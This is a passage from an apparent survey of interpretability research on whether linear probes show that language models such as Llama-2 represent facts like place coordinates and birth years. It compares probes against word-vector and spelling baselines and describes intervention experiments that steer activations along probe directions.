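A probe can score well on random tags without being too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* makes this objection after finding that its own probe scored 74% on random tags, although other tests had suggested that the probe learned little on its own. If an activation clearly identifies the word, even a weak probe can attach an arbitrary tag to it. Hewitt and Liang found signs of this in ELMo, where the same linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first but more selective, probably because the second layer identifies words less clearly.

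Control tasks are less useful for names that occur only once. No probe can predict random coordinates for places outside its training data, so its selectivity there would equal its R². The same would be true of a probe given only the name's spelling. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" a property, but a spelling probe would also pass that test for place names.

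### What activations add to a baseline

A more informative control keeps the true labels but replaces the activations with a baseline input, such as word vectors. The simplest version subtracts the baseline's score from the model's. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this can mislead because the two inputs may contain different information. Suppose word vectors and activations each predict birth year with an R² of 0.50. The difference is zero whether they contain the same half of the information or each contains the half that the other lacks.

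Conditional probing fits one probe to the baseline B and another to B and the activation H joined together:

gain = R²(B and H) − R²(B)

In the example, the gain is zero if the halves are the same and 0.50 if they are different. Hewitt and colleagues measured the gain in bits for categories such as parts of speech. When they used ELMo's input vectors as the baseline, the first layer's advantage over the second in part-of-speech information fell from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Much of the information apparently lost between the layers was already in the input vectors.

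### Word vectors for the same names

Static embeddings are a natural baseline for recalled facts, because each word has one fixed vector and no network processes the name. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) tested them on the coordinates of 3,527 cities, measuring how much smaller a probe's average error was than with shuffled coordinates. Linear probes cut the error by 50% with Word2Vec, a set of static embeddings, 56% with the larger version of BERT, and 36% to 47% with the other four language models. With a small neural network as the probe, Word2Vec did best.

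Word2Vec had an advantage in the comparison because it was trained on about 100 billion words of news, while BERT was trained on only 3.3 billion words. The language models were also very small by later standards. Gurnee and Tegmark blamed model size for the weak results, but they did not test word vectors on their own data.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz used static word embeddings to predict the coordinates of the world places and the years of death of the historical figures. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors and kept the original ridge probe and train-test split. R² for coordinates was 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText. For year of death, it was 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57, respectively. Llama-2-7B had scored 0.88 for coordinates and 0.79 for year of death.

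The gap depends on what the layers do with the name. The greater length of the activations doesn't explain it, because R² fell by at most 0.02 when Barenholtz compressed Llama-2's 4,096 entries to 300, the length of the word vectors. Better input vectors don't explain it either. Averaging Llama-2's own input vectors over all the tokens of a name gave 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death, about the same as the static embeddings.

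Concatenating the GloVe vectors with Llama-2's activations, as in conditional probing, did not noticeably raise R². The activations therefore already contain nearly everything a linear probe can get from GloVe about these targets, so subtracting GloVe's R² from Llama-2's is a fair measure of what Llama-2 adds. The difference is 0.41 for latitude, 0.35 for longitude and 0.28 for year of death.

To see what location information the word vectors might contain, Barenholtz looked for common words whose similarity to a place's name correlates with the place's coordinates. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "learnt", and western places to words such as "ucla" and "purdue", both American universities. Southern places were closer to "mozambican" and "dengue". The strongest correlations were about 0.45. A weighted sum of many such similarities gives a rough location.

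### Vectors for identified people and places

An average of word vectors can't distinguish Dallas County in Iowa from a Dallas County elsewhere if the name does not mention the state. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own fixed vector. Training adjusts that vector to predict which words appear around links to the article and which other articles it is linked with. The table covers only the 89% of places and 63% of historical figures that have such vectors. The within-group columns show the correlation between predictions and true values after subtracting each country's or century's average from both.

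| Input to the probe | Latitude / longitude, R² | Median error, km | Within countries, r | Year of death, R² | Median error, years | Within centuries, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 | 0.04 |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 0.62 | 160 | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.65 | 150 | 0.07 |
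| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 | 0.12 |

For year of death, the article vectors do about as well as Llama-2-7B. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.04 to 0.05. For places, the article vectors match Pythia-2.8B in R² and score about 0.11 lower than Llama-2.

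The article vectors and Pythia have nearly the same R² for places, but Pythia's median error is half as large. Because R² depends on squared errors, Pythia's errors are probably fairly small for most places and very large for a few, while the article vectors' errors are moderate almost everywhere. Llama-2's median error is less than a third of the article vectors'. These differences matter when judging whether a model contains a map, but they are mostly not visible in R².

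The tie on year of death also depends on the random split. When Barenholtz held out whole periods, R² was −0.27 for the article vectors and 0.19 for Llama-2, although the two tests did not cover exactly the same people. The date information in Llama-2's activations carries over to unseen periods better than the information in the article vectors.

Barenholtz concedes that the article vectors have an unfair advantage. The experimenter looks up the right article for each person or place, whereas Llama-2 has to work out which one is meant from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. He uses them only to show that fixed associations can support most of the score once the right article is known. The word averages ignore word order, so they probably understate what simple associations can do. The largest language model in the comparison is Llama-2-7B, so the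 results may not hold for larger or newer models.

### The right country and the right century

Barenholtz argues that Llama-2's advantage comes mostly from sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. Countries account for 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude, and centuries account for 99.6% of the variance in year of death. Every input predicts poorly within these groups. Llama-2's correlation with latitude within countries is about 0.35, against 0.06 for GloVe on the same places, and no input's correlation with year of death within centuries exceeds 0.14. People from one country or century share institutions, events and vocabulary, so word associations should work well for this kind of sorting. A map or timeline should also show the right order within each group.

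The within-century figures are weaker evidence than they look. Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for everyone who died in the same century, and R² rose from 0.78 to 0.94. So about 16 of the 22 percentage points of variance that the probe left unexplained came from scatter among predictions for people who died in the same century. The death years have a standard deviation of about 450 years, so this scatter is about 180 years, or nearly two centuries.

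With that much noise, even a smooth timeline would order people badly within a century. If the predictions rose with the true date at the same average rate within centuries as across them, the correlation within centuries would be about 0.12, which is what Barenholtz measured. The low correlation shows that the probe is imprecise, but it is not evidence that the model sorts people into centuries rather than placing them on a noisy timeline.

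For places, the same calculation gives more support to the sorting account. Within countries, a uniformly noisy map with Llama-2's errors would have correlations of about 0.5 for latitude and 0.45 for longitude, but the measured values were 0.35 and 0.23. The predictions follow location within a country only about half as strongly as across the world.

The activations contain more detail than those predictions show. Barenholtz removed the part of the activations that was linearly predictable from the country, essentially by subtracting each country's average activation, and fitted a new probe to the rest. The new probe's within-country correlations were 0.55 and 0.53, much higher than the original probe's. The original probe minimised the total squared error, nearly all of which depends on getting the country right, so using directions that only help within countries would have reduced that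 error very little.

After this removal, R² over the whole world fell to 0.01 or less. A perfect map would have lost almost as much, because subtracting each country's average leaves only the distances from the middle of each country, which make up 3% to 4% of the variance. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the activations encode only countries.

Word vectors also account for part of the detail within countries. When Barenholtz also removed what GloVe could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell from 0.55 to 0.46 and from 0.53 to 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions lowered them by only 0.01.

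Shuffling labels within each group can also separate groups from finer detail. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. Shuffling the labels among activations at the same position would not lower such a probe's score. The real probes scored higher than this control by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. Shuffling coordinates within each country would be a similar test for places.

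### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Spelling is a cruder baseline than word vectors, because it contains nothing learned from other text. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg uses it to put published probe scores on a common scale. The experimenter first chooses a limited description of the input, such as the letters in a name. The floor is the R² available from that description, the ceiling is the R² available from the full input, and the headroom is the gap between them. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

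U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 for a probe that does no better than the limited description and 1 for a probe that reaches the ceiling.

For the datasets of Gurnee and Tegmark, Garg counted every run of two to four characters in each name. "Iowa", for example, contains "Io", "ow", "wa", "Iow", "owa" and "Iowa". He fitted ridge regression, boosted decision trees and a small neural network to the counts and kept whichever did best on validation data. For world places, this reached an R² of 0.61. He set the ceiling to 1, so the score of 0.91 for Llama-2-70B becomes

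U = (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77

| Dataset | Probe R², Llama-2-7B / 70B | Floor from spelling (95% interval) | U, 7B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.61 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.46 (0.44 to 0.48) | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.22 / 0.36 | 0.33 (0.29 to 0.37) | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.60 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.46 / 0.58 |
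| Songs, films and books | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.16 (0.05 to 0.28) | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.45 (0.43 to 0.47) | 0.21 / 0.54 |

The 7B model's probe has an R² of 0.79 both for historical figures and for songs, films and books, but it recovers 46% of the headroom for historical figures and 75% for the creative works. Part of the difference may come from keeping all of a creator's works on the same side of the train-test split, which makes spelling rules learned from one artist's name useless for another's.

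For both world places and historical figures, spelling does at least as well as the averaged word vectors did on nearly the same test names. This makes the word-vector results weaker evidence that associations in text carry location. A probe on averaged word vectors may partly learn from its labels that names with a certain word belong to a certain region, which it could do even if the vectors contained no information about how people use the words. The article vectors are better evidence because each article has its own vector, and a test article's vector never appears in training.

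The New York scores are within or below the floor's interval, so clues such as borough names and numbers could explain them, as Garg notes. U can be negative even if the activation contains knowledge that the spelling lacks, because the probe reads only the last token, where the model may have discarded some of the spelling. Conditional probing would detect such knowledge. Garg proves that, with ideal predictors, U can be lower but never higher than what the activations add to the limited description. He ran conditional probes on other tasks but not on the New York places.

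U is approximate for all six datasets. The spelling of a name nearly always identifies the place, so an ideal predictor with unlimited knowledge would reach the ceiling from spelling alone. The estimated floor is instead the score that ordinary regression methods can reach using the spelling and the training labels, so a better method would raise the floor and lower U. The ceiling of 1 may be too high, which would make U too low, because it may be impossible for any model to learn the exact location of an obscure school from public text. If the best achievable R² for New York were 0.5, the 70B model's U would be 0.18 instead of 0.04.

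The choice of baseline matters even more. If the article vectors replaced spelling as the baseline, Llama-2-7B would recover about half of the headroom for places and at most a tenth for year of death. A spelling floor measures how well the name alone predicts the attribute. The article vectors do not fit Garg's definition of a floor, because they contain information from Wikipedia that is not in the name. They show how much a simpler method can learn from a large body of text.

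### When the conversation gives away the trait

The spelling and word counts predict user traits so well that probes have almost no room to do better. Garg compared predictions from the text with those from Chen and colleagues' probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, using accuracy because the traits are categories.

| Trait | Text counts (95% interval) | Probe after a question about the user | Probe at the end of the user's message |
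|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.98 (0.97 to 0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89 to 0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95 to 0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The counts did as well when they covered only the user's own messages, so the clues do not come from the chatbot's replies. U is unstable here because a floor of 0.98 leaves only 0.02 of headroom, so one percentage point of accuracy changes U by 0.5. Garg therefore compares the accuracies directly.

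This outcome is likely whatever the model does, because the role-played conversations are designed to reveal the trait. Garg says the accuracies cannot establish whether Llama-2-Chat has a model of its user.

Text counts also predicted whether statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller were true, with accuracies of 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of statements. Similar accuracy from a classifier on activations would therefore provide little evidence about how the model represents magnitude. The comparisons across notations described earlier may be harder to solve from the text alone, but a high accuracy there still needs to be compared with the accuracy of text counts.

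### How headroom disappears

Garg identifies two reasons why headroom can vanish. For example, the task might be to predict someone's net worth from a text that states the value of their house but gives only hints about their savings. The house value is the limited description, and the hints are the extra evidence.

If nobody in the dataset has much in savings, the house value alone predicts net worth almost perfectly. The floor is then so close to the ceiling that inferring savings correctly barely raises a model's score. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. The gap also closes when savings vary a great deal but the hints are too vague to estimate them. Garg calls this weak identification, and here the ceiling drops because no model can do much better than the house value allows.

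He demonstrates the difference with small transformers that combine the results of simulated scientific studies. Each study reports an estimate and its sampling variance. The true effects also differ between studies by an unknown amount, which the model must infer to weight the studies properly. The probe predicts the logarithm of the total weight. The floor comes from the sampling variances alone, and he can compute both the floor and the ceiling exactly because the data are simulated.

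On data like the training data, the probe's R² was 0.64, with a floor of 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.82, so U was 0.78. On noisier studies, R² fell to 0.40, but the floor was 0.09 and the ceiling 0.47, so U was 0.82. The noisier data contained less information about the target, mostly because of weak identification, and the probe recovered about the same share of what was available. The lower R² therefore doesn't suggest that the model's representation got worse. Conditional probing alone would not have shown this, because the gain over the baseline also fell by about half.

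Nobody can calculate the ceiling this way for real names and conversations. If a probe does worse on obscure people than on famous ones, the raw score can't show whether the model represents obscure people less well or its training text contained too little about them for any model to learn the answer.

### What a matching baseline shows

A model may still represent an attribute when a baseline matches the probe's score, because R² measures only how close the predictions are, not what produced them. For example, the Argentine town of Trelew has a Welsh name because Welsh settlers founded it. A spelling rule would place it in Wales, while a model that has learned its location would place it in Patagonia. If a dataset contains few such names, the rule and the model can have similar scores while relying on different information. Barenholtz recommends testing on items whose true location or date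 differs from what their names suggest.

The baseline weakens the case for a representation, because evidence favors an explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation than under the alternative. Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn a mass of superficial statistics or more coherent representations of the world, and took their results as evidence for coherent representations. Static embeddings are a good example of superficial statistics, yet they also give substantial scores and work on unseen names. A high R² alone is therefore expected under both explanations. Llama-2's smaller errors on places are harder to get from fixed vectors, but Barenholtz notes that they could come from richer word associations or from something different in kind.

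One reply is that a language model's map is still a real representation even if the model learned it from word statistics. Liétard and colleagues point out that texts often mention Copenhagen and Malmö together because a bridge connects them, and that places in one municipality share its name. They conjecture that a model could build a fairly detailed map from thousands of such facts. Distances between enough pairs of cities determine the shape of a map, so rough distances inferred from shared mentions could determine it approximately. On this view, the success of the article vectors might mean that they contain a crude map too.

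This reply explains how a map could arise, but it does not show that one has. Word associations could equally produce a set of regions with no consistent layout, which would explain the poor results on held-out continents. The reply also omits a difference between the two kinds of vector. On the philosophical accounts described at the start, a representation has to play a part in what a system does. Wikipedia2Vec's vectors sit unused in a file until an experimenter fits a probe to them, whereas Llama-2's later layers compute the next word from its activations. If those layers use the information about latitude, that information could count as a representation in Llama-2 but not in the file.

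## Whether the model uses the direction the probe finds

To test whether a model's later layers depend on the direction a probe found, researchers change an activation along that direction, let the model finish its computation, and compare the new answer with the original one. They call this an intervention.

### Shifting and swapping

The simplest intervention is a shift. Let v be the probe's direction, scaled to length one, and let a be the activation at the last token of "Karl Popper". The experimenter pauses the model at the chosen layer, replaces a with

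a + αv

and lets the remaining layers run. The number α determines how far the activation moves, and its sign determines which way. The activation's position along every direction at right angles to v stays the same.

In a swap, a second person determines the size of the shift. Suppose Popper's activation lies at 2 along v, and the activation of someone born in 1985 lies at 5. The experimenter adds 3v to Popper's activation, which moves it to 5. In general, the edited activation is

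a_base + (v·a_source − v·a_base) v

where the base is the person the question is about and the source is the person who supplies the new value.

If the later layers read the birth year only along v, the model should now answer that Popper was born in about 1985. Emneby and colleagues call a direction intervention-faithful to the extent that the output matches the correct output for the new value. Most studies apply easier tests, such as whether the answer moves in the right direction or changes at all. These tests provide weaker evidence, because an edit that merely damages the activation can also change the answer.

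### Editing Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui shifted activations along the PLS directions from their decoding experiments. For each attribute, they tested 100 people or places not used for fitting, with 80 shift sizes (α) covering the range of positions in the training data. They edited five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the end of the name, because later parts of a network can undo a change made at a single point.

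The table shows some of Llama-2-13B's answers, with α scaled so that 1 is the largest shift.

| α | Popper's birth year, first PLS direction | Popper's birth year, fifth PLS direction | Population of Zittau, first PLS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 | 25,000 |
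| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 12,000 |

The Spearman correlation between α and the stated value was 0.91, 0.98 and 0.98 for these three directions, but it doesn't measure how far the answers moved. One-tenth of the largest shift raised the stated population of Zittau, a German town, from 40,000 to 10 million. Popper's stated birth year fell to 1619 for some moderate negative shifts along the first direction and then rose again. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the jumps partly reflect which numbers are common in the training text, such as the populations of China and the world.

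The correlation, averaged over the 100 test cases, was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation and 0.90 for the year a person started work, but only 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its direction controls the answer. Elevation was the hardest attribute to decode but one of the easiest to edit, while edits to population had less consistent effects even though it was much easier to decode.

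The edits also changed answers about other attributes. Shifting along a birth-year direction moved the stated death year with a correlation of 0.68, which is partly reasonable because lifespans are limited. But side effects were large in general, averaging 0.58 across all pairs of attributes in Llama-2-13B, compared with 0.85 for the intended effects. In Llama-2-7B, side effects averaged 0.53 and intended effects 0.65. The 0.85 average is hard to reconcile with the much lower figures for population and longitude, so the size of the 13B model's advantage is uncertain.

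These side effects are a useful control because the main results include no shifts along random directions. In Llama-2-7B, shifting activations along a direction fitted to one attribute changed answers about another attribute almost as consistently as answers about the fitted one. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model has directions for small and large numbers that are shared across attributes, and that it converts these into a year or a population depending on the question. If so, the edits show that the model uses these directions, but not that they are specific to birth year.

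### Who was born first

A model might read a birth year differently when stating it than when comparing it with someone else's. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested comparisons by asking Llama 3 8B questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They built 5,000 pairs from people and places whose values the model could state correctly. Even with the best of ten prompts, the model correctly answered only about 75% of the questions about births and deaths and 56% of those about latitude, where guessing would give 50%.

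Researchers fitted PLS to the activations at the names, then shifted only the activation at the second name along the first PLS direction. For births and deaths, this changed many more of the model's answers than a shift along a random direction. The effect appeared only in roughly the first half of the layers, probably because attention has copied the relevant information to later tokens by the second half. For latitude, the PLS direction did only slightly better than a random one.

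Birth-year comparisons gave similar results in two other models. In Mistral 7B, the effect peaked at about layer 11 and disappeared by layer 16. In Qwen2.5 7B, it peaked twice, near layers 3 and 12, and disappeared at around layer 16. Qwen answered only 58% of the comparisons correctly with its best prompt, so a change in its answers is weaker evidence of a change in how it compares years.

Another weakness of the score is that it counts every changed answer. Moving Messi's birth year later should only change answers from "no" to "yes". Counting only correct changes would give better evidence that the model had compared the edited year with the other one. El-Shangiti and colleagues also did not test how much their results depend on the size of the shift.

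### Pushing a sum upwards

Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test on four-digit addition in Mistral-7B. They took the weights of a probe for the model's answer, scaled them to length one, and added twice this vector to the activations at six consecutive layers as the model wrote each token. They counted an edit as successful if the answer became larger. Editing layers 14 to 19 worked best, succeeding on 73% of 1,000 problems, far more than a control that pushed each activation along its own direction. Subtracting the vector lowered the answer at similar rates.

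For example, the model normally gave the correct answer to 2936 + 3519, which is 6455. After the edit at layers 14 to 19, it answered 12515. The same edit at layers 0 to 5 produced meaningless strings of letters, and at layers 25 to 30 it had no effect.

In a more precise edit, Zhu and colleagues calculated how far to move the activation for the probe to output a particular new answer, but the model kept giving the original one. They suggest the edit failed because adding a vector takes the activation outside the region the model normally uses. Another possible reason is that the edit was too small, which can happen when a probe has large weights on directions along which activations barely vary.

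### How the ridge penalty changes the direction

Emneby and colleagues show that the choice between OLS and ridge regression can determine whether an intervention works. Their derivation uses the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated, so we can calculate the probe's weight on each component separately.

For one component, let z_j be the position of person j's activation along it and f_j the person's birth year, both with their means subtracted. Ridge regression chooses the weight w that minimizes

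Σ(w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w(Σz_j² + λ) = Σz_j f_j. Dividing both sides by the number of people, n, gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

where the covariance is between position and birth year, and the variance is that of the positions. For OLS, λ is zero, so the weight is the covariance divided by the variance.

A component unrelated to birth year will still have some covariance with it in a finite sample. For a sample of size n, this covariance is typically about σ_z σ_f/√n, where σ_z is the standard deviation of positions along the component and σ_f is the standard deviation of birth years. OLS divides the covariance by σ_z², which gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_z√n), so the weight grows as the component varies less. In ridge regression, the divisor cannot fall below λ/n, so the weight instead approaches zero as the component's variance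 does.

For example, suppose there are 8,000 people, birth years have a variance of 1, and λ is 10,000, so λ/n is 1.25. One component has a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.3 with birth year. Another 4,000 components each have a variance of 0.01 and are unrelated to birth year.

| | OLS | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the useful component | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Typical weight on each unrelated component | 0.11 | 0.0009 |
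| Useful component's share of the total squared weight | 0.05% | 81% |

The OLS direction points almost entirely along the unrelated components. Each explains only about 1/8,000 of the variance in the training data, but 4,000 of them together explain half. This is the same overfitting that lets an OLS probe fit random numbers.

The example also suggests why the precise edit to the sums might have failed. The length of the shortest edit that raises a probe's reading by a given amount is that amount divided by the length of the probe's weight vector. To raise the reading by one standard deviation, the shortest edit has a length of 7.9 for the ridge probe but only 0.14 for the OLS probe. Zhu and colleagues used a penalty of 0.1 with 7,200 training problems, so their probe may have behaved much like OLS. We can't be sure, because the effect of a penalty depends on the scale of the activations.

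A very large penalty can instead give too much weight to the components that vary most. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, and chance covariances are largest for these components. In the birth-year data, the top principal component has a variance of 25,570. If it were unrelated to birth year, its chance covariance would typically be about 1.8, three times the covariance of the useful component in the example. The penalty therefore needs to be large enough to suppress the components that barely vary, but not so large that the most variable ones get the largest weights by chance.

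Emneby and colleagues cite a precedent from brain imaging, where Haufe and others showed in 2014 that a decoder can give a large weight to a measurement channel that carries no signal. Researchers could not test those weights by intervention, which is possible in a language model.

### Swapping birth years in Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues tested the theory with prompts such as "Karl Popper was born in 19". They read the probability that Llama-2-7B gave to each possible next digit and calculated the expected decade, which is the average of the digits weighted by probability. For example, if the model gave 2 and 4 a probability of one-half each, the expected decade would be 3. After each swap, they calculated the squared difference between the expected decade and the source person's true decade. They call the average of these squared differences the intervention loss.

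For comparison, the study used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which looks for a direction by its effects on the output rather than by predicting birth year from the activations. DAS starts with a random direction, replaces one person's position along it with another's, and measures how far the model's answer is from the second person's birth decade. It then adjusts the direction to reduce this error and repeats the process.

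| Direction | Error in predicting birth year, training data | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

The OLS probe had the lowest prediction error, but swapping along its direction gave the same loss as not intervening. Part of the reason is that activations for different people differ little along this direction, so a swap typically moved the activation by only about 0.2, compared with 2.8 for the ridge probe. To check whether some combination of the OLS probe's components might still matter, Emneby and colleagues ran DAS within the 100 components with the largest OLS weights and found no direction that affected the answer. These components held only 35% of the probe's squared weight, so the check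 was not exhaustive.

In a separate check, they used half of the prompts to find the principal components and the other half to measure the components' covariances with birth year. Of the 4,096 components, 3,976 had covariances within three standard errors of zero. Chance alone would put about 11 outside that range, so most of the other 120 probably carry information about birth year.

The ridge direction was close to the DAS direction, at an angle of 26 degrees, even though the ridge probe was fitted only to birth years. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always within 3 degrees of a right angle. The probe also gave almost no weight to the top principal component, so its direction was not simply that of the largest variation. As the penalty increased, the ridge direction turned steadily towards the DAS direction and then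 away again.

The DAS direction gave the most control but was a poor predictor: a linear readout from it has an R² of about 0.31, compared with 0.75 for the ridge probe on the same data. A probe can improve its predictions by using other directions to subtract irrelevant variation. Later layers may do something similar, but a swap along one direction doesn't require this subtraction.

The swaps also only partly controlled the model's answer. If every swap moved the answer the same fraction of the way from the base's decade to the source's, a fall in loss from 13.7 to 7.07 would mean the answer moved about 28% of the way. For DAS, the figure is 32%. These are rough estimates, because the model makes mistakes even without any edit.

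The loss also doesn't show whether the swap inserts the source's decade or only erases the base's. If the birth years were spread evenly over the century, always answering with the middle of the century would give a loss of 8.25, not much worse than the ridge probe's. Testing the same base person with several sources would show which one happens, since the answers should change with the source only if the swap inserts new information.

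The evidence comes from one language model and one attribute, at the layer where interventions worked best. Emneby and colleagues also chose the ridge penalty by its intervention loss and evaluated it on the same data. This probably did not inflate the result much, because they compared only about a dozen penalties. But most researchers choose the penalty that gives the best predictions on held-out data, and the study does not report how well such a probe controls the answer. The derivation explains why OLS can fail but does not explain why ridge regression should succeed. It also covers only continuous targets, while most probes in practice are classifiers.

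### A probe that predicts new data but controls nothing

In Llama-2-7B, the OLS probe had a higher error than the ridge probe on held-out people, which was enough to raise doubts about the OLS probe. Its held-out error was not higher than the ridge probe's in a second experiment by Emneby and colleagues, which used a four-layer transformer that other researchers had trained on sequences of three symbols. A process with three hidden states generates the symbols, and the best way to predict the next symbol is to track the probability of each hidden state. The probes predicted these probabilities from the activations.

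The OLS probe had a lower error on held-out sequences than the ridge probe (0.0004 versus 0.005), but steering with it barely changed the output. Sampling noise can't explain this failure, because it persisted when Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes to every possible sequence of one to eight symbols. The intervention loss was then 0.214 for OLS, 0.0020 for ridge regression and 0.0019 for DAS. The directions the OLS probe used had a real relationship with the hidden-state probabilities, but changing the activations along them had almost no effect on the output.

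One direction held 91.5% of the OLS probe's squared weight, but the variance along it was only about 10⁻¹⁸. The standard deviation was therefore about a billionth, smaller than typical rounding errors in a neural network. Many regression programs would discard such a direction automatically. The experiment shows that a probe can predict new data accurately even when its direction doesn't control the output, but not how often this happens in practice.

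### Relations that a model does not report

A probe can also decode information that is missing from the model's own answers. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight open models text descriptions of engineering sketches. The descriptions contained only each shape's type and numeric parameters. The models had to choose the relation between two shapes from eight options, such as parallel, tangent or no constraint.

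Linear classifiers on the activations scored between 0.68 and 0.73 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each relation equal weight. Guessing would score 0.125. The models' own answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34, and Mistral-7B chose the same relation 99.8% of the time. Correcting for each model's preference for certain labels raised these scores only to between 0.14 and 0.38.

Liang and colleagues then tried to steer three of the models from "no constraint" to "parallel" by adding a vector pointing from the average activation for one relation to the average for the other. Even with the largest push, at most 7% of answers changed to "parallel", and random directions did about as well. When they tried to steer answers about a sketch from "underconstrained" to "well constrained", none changed to the target.

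In another experiment, they corrupted the input for one shape and then restored its original activation at a later layer. This often repaired the classifier's prediction, which shows that earlier activations affect the ones the classifier reads. They did not measure the effect on the model's answer, so the experiment does not show that the model uses the relation to answer.

A failed intervention is hard to interpret when the model already does badly at the task. The latitude comparisons in Llama 3 had the same problem. The models may have contained the relation without using it, or the classifier may have computed it from geometric details in the activations. The second explanation is plausible because a method without a language model reached a macro-F1 of about 0.70 from the raw parameters. Fine-tuning on 400 labelled examples raised the three models' scores to between 0.64 and 0.70, but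 fine-tuning can change the activations as well as how the model uses them, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right.

The study's evidence about numeric probes is also indirect, because its labels are categories and its steering vectors come from averages instead of probe weights.

### Steering along a curve

A shift along a straight line can make the stated year earlier or later, but representations of years may follow a curve. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Alexander Modell fitted such a curve to the release dates of songs, films and books in Llama-2-7B. For each year z, the fit gives a vector φ(z) that estimates how activations for works from that year differ from the overall average. To steer the model towards a year, he replaced the activation a at the end of the title with

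a + 100 φ(z)

He tried this at each of the 32 layers, with target years from 1950 to 2020, on 200 works from each decade. He measured success by the probability that the model completed the prompt with a year within two years of the target. Steering worked best at layers 8 and 14, depending on when the work was released, and had some success across the range of target years. The edits rarely stopped the model from giving a year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

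These results show that the model's answers depend on the directions that make up the curve. The only comparison was with the unedited model, so the results do not show whether the curve controls the answer better than a straight line would.

The effect on the answer of changing the release year in the activation at the end of the title fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. The comparison experiments also had no effect in later layers. However, the year remained about as easy to decode in those layers as in the middle ones. A probe fitted at the layer with the highest R² may therefore be reading information that the model has already finished using at that token.

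### Interventions that mislead

An intervention can also make an unused direction look as if the model uses it. Emneby and colleagues cite Makelov and others (2024), who warn that edits can push activations to values that never occur naturally and trigger pathways the model doesn't otherwise use.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose an activation has two entries, x and y. The first varies with birth year, but later layers ignore it. The second is always zero in ordinary text, but later layers would change the stated year if it were not. The model doesn't use either entry to recall birth years. Now swap activations along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. If the source's x is larger than the base's by d, the swap adds

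(d/2, d/2)

to the base's activation. The stated year moves towards the source's because y is no longer zero, although y plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

Emneby and colleagues try to limit this risk by using only positions along v that the source's activation has. This does not fully remove the risk because, as in the example, the edited activation as a whole may not occur naturally even when its position along v does.

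DAS is more prone to this problem than a probe because it searches for any direction that changes the output in the right way. In the example, it could find the diagonal. A ridge probe would find only x, which has no effect, because y never varies and so would get no weight. But in Llama-2-7B, the ridge direction did affect the answer, and it was close to the DAS direction. This makes it less likely that the whole effect comes from pathways the model doesn't normally use, though they could contribute to the small advantage of DAS.

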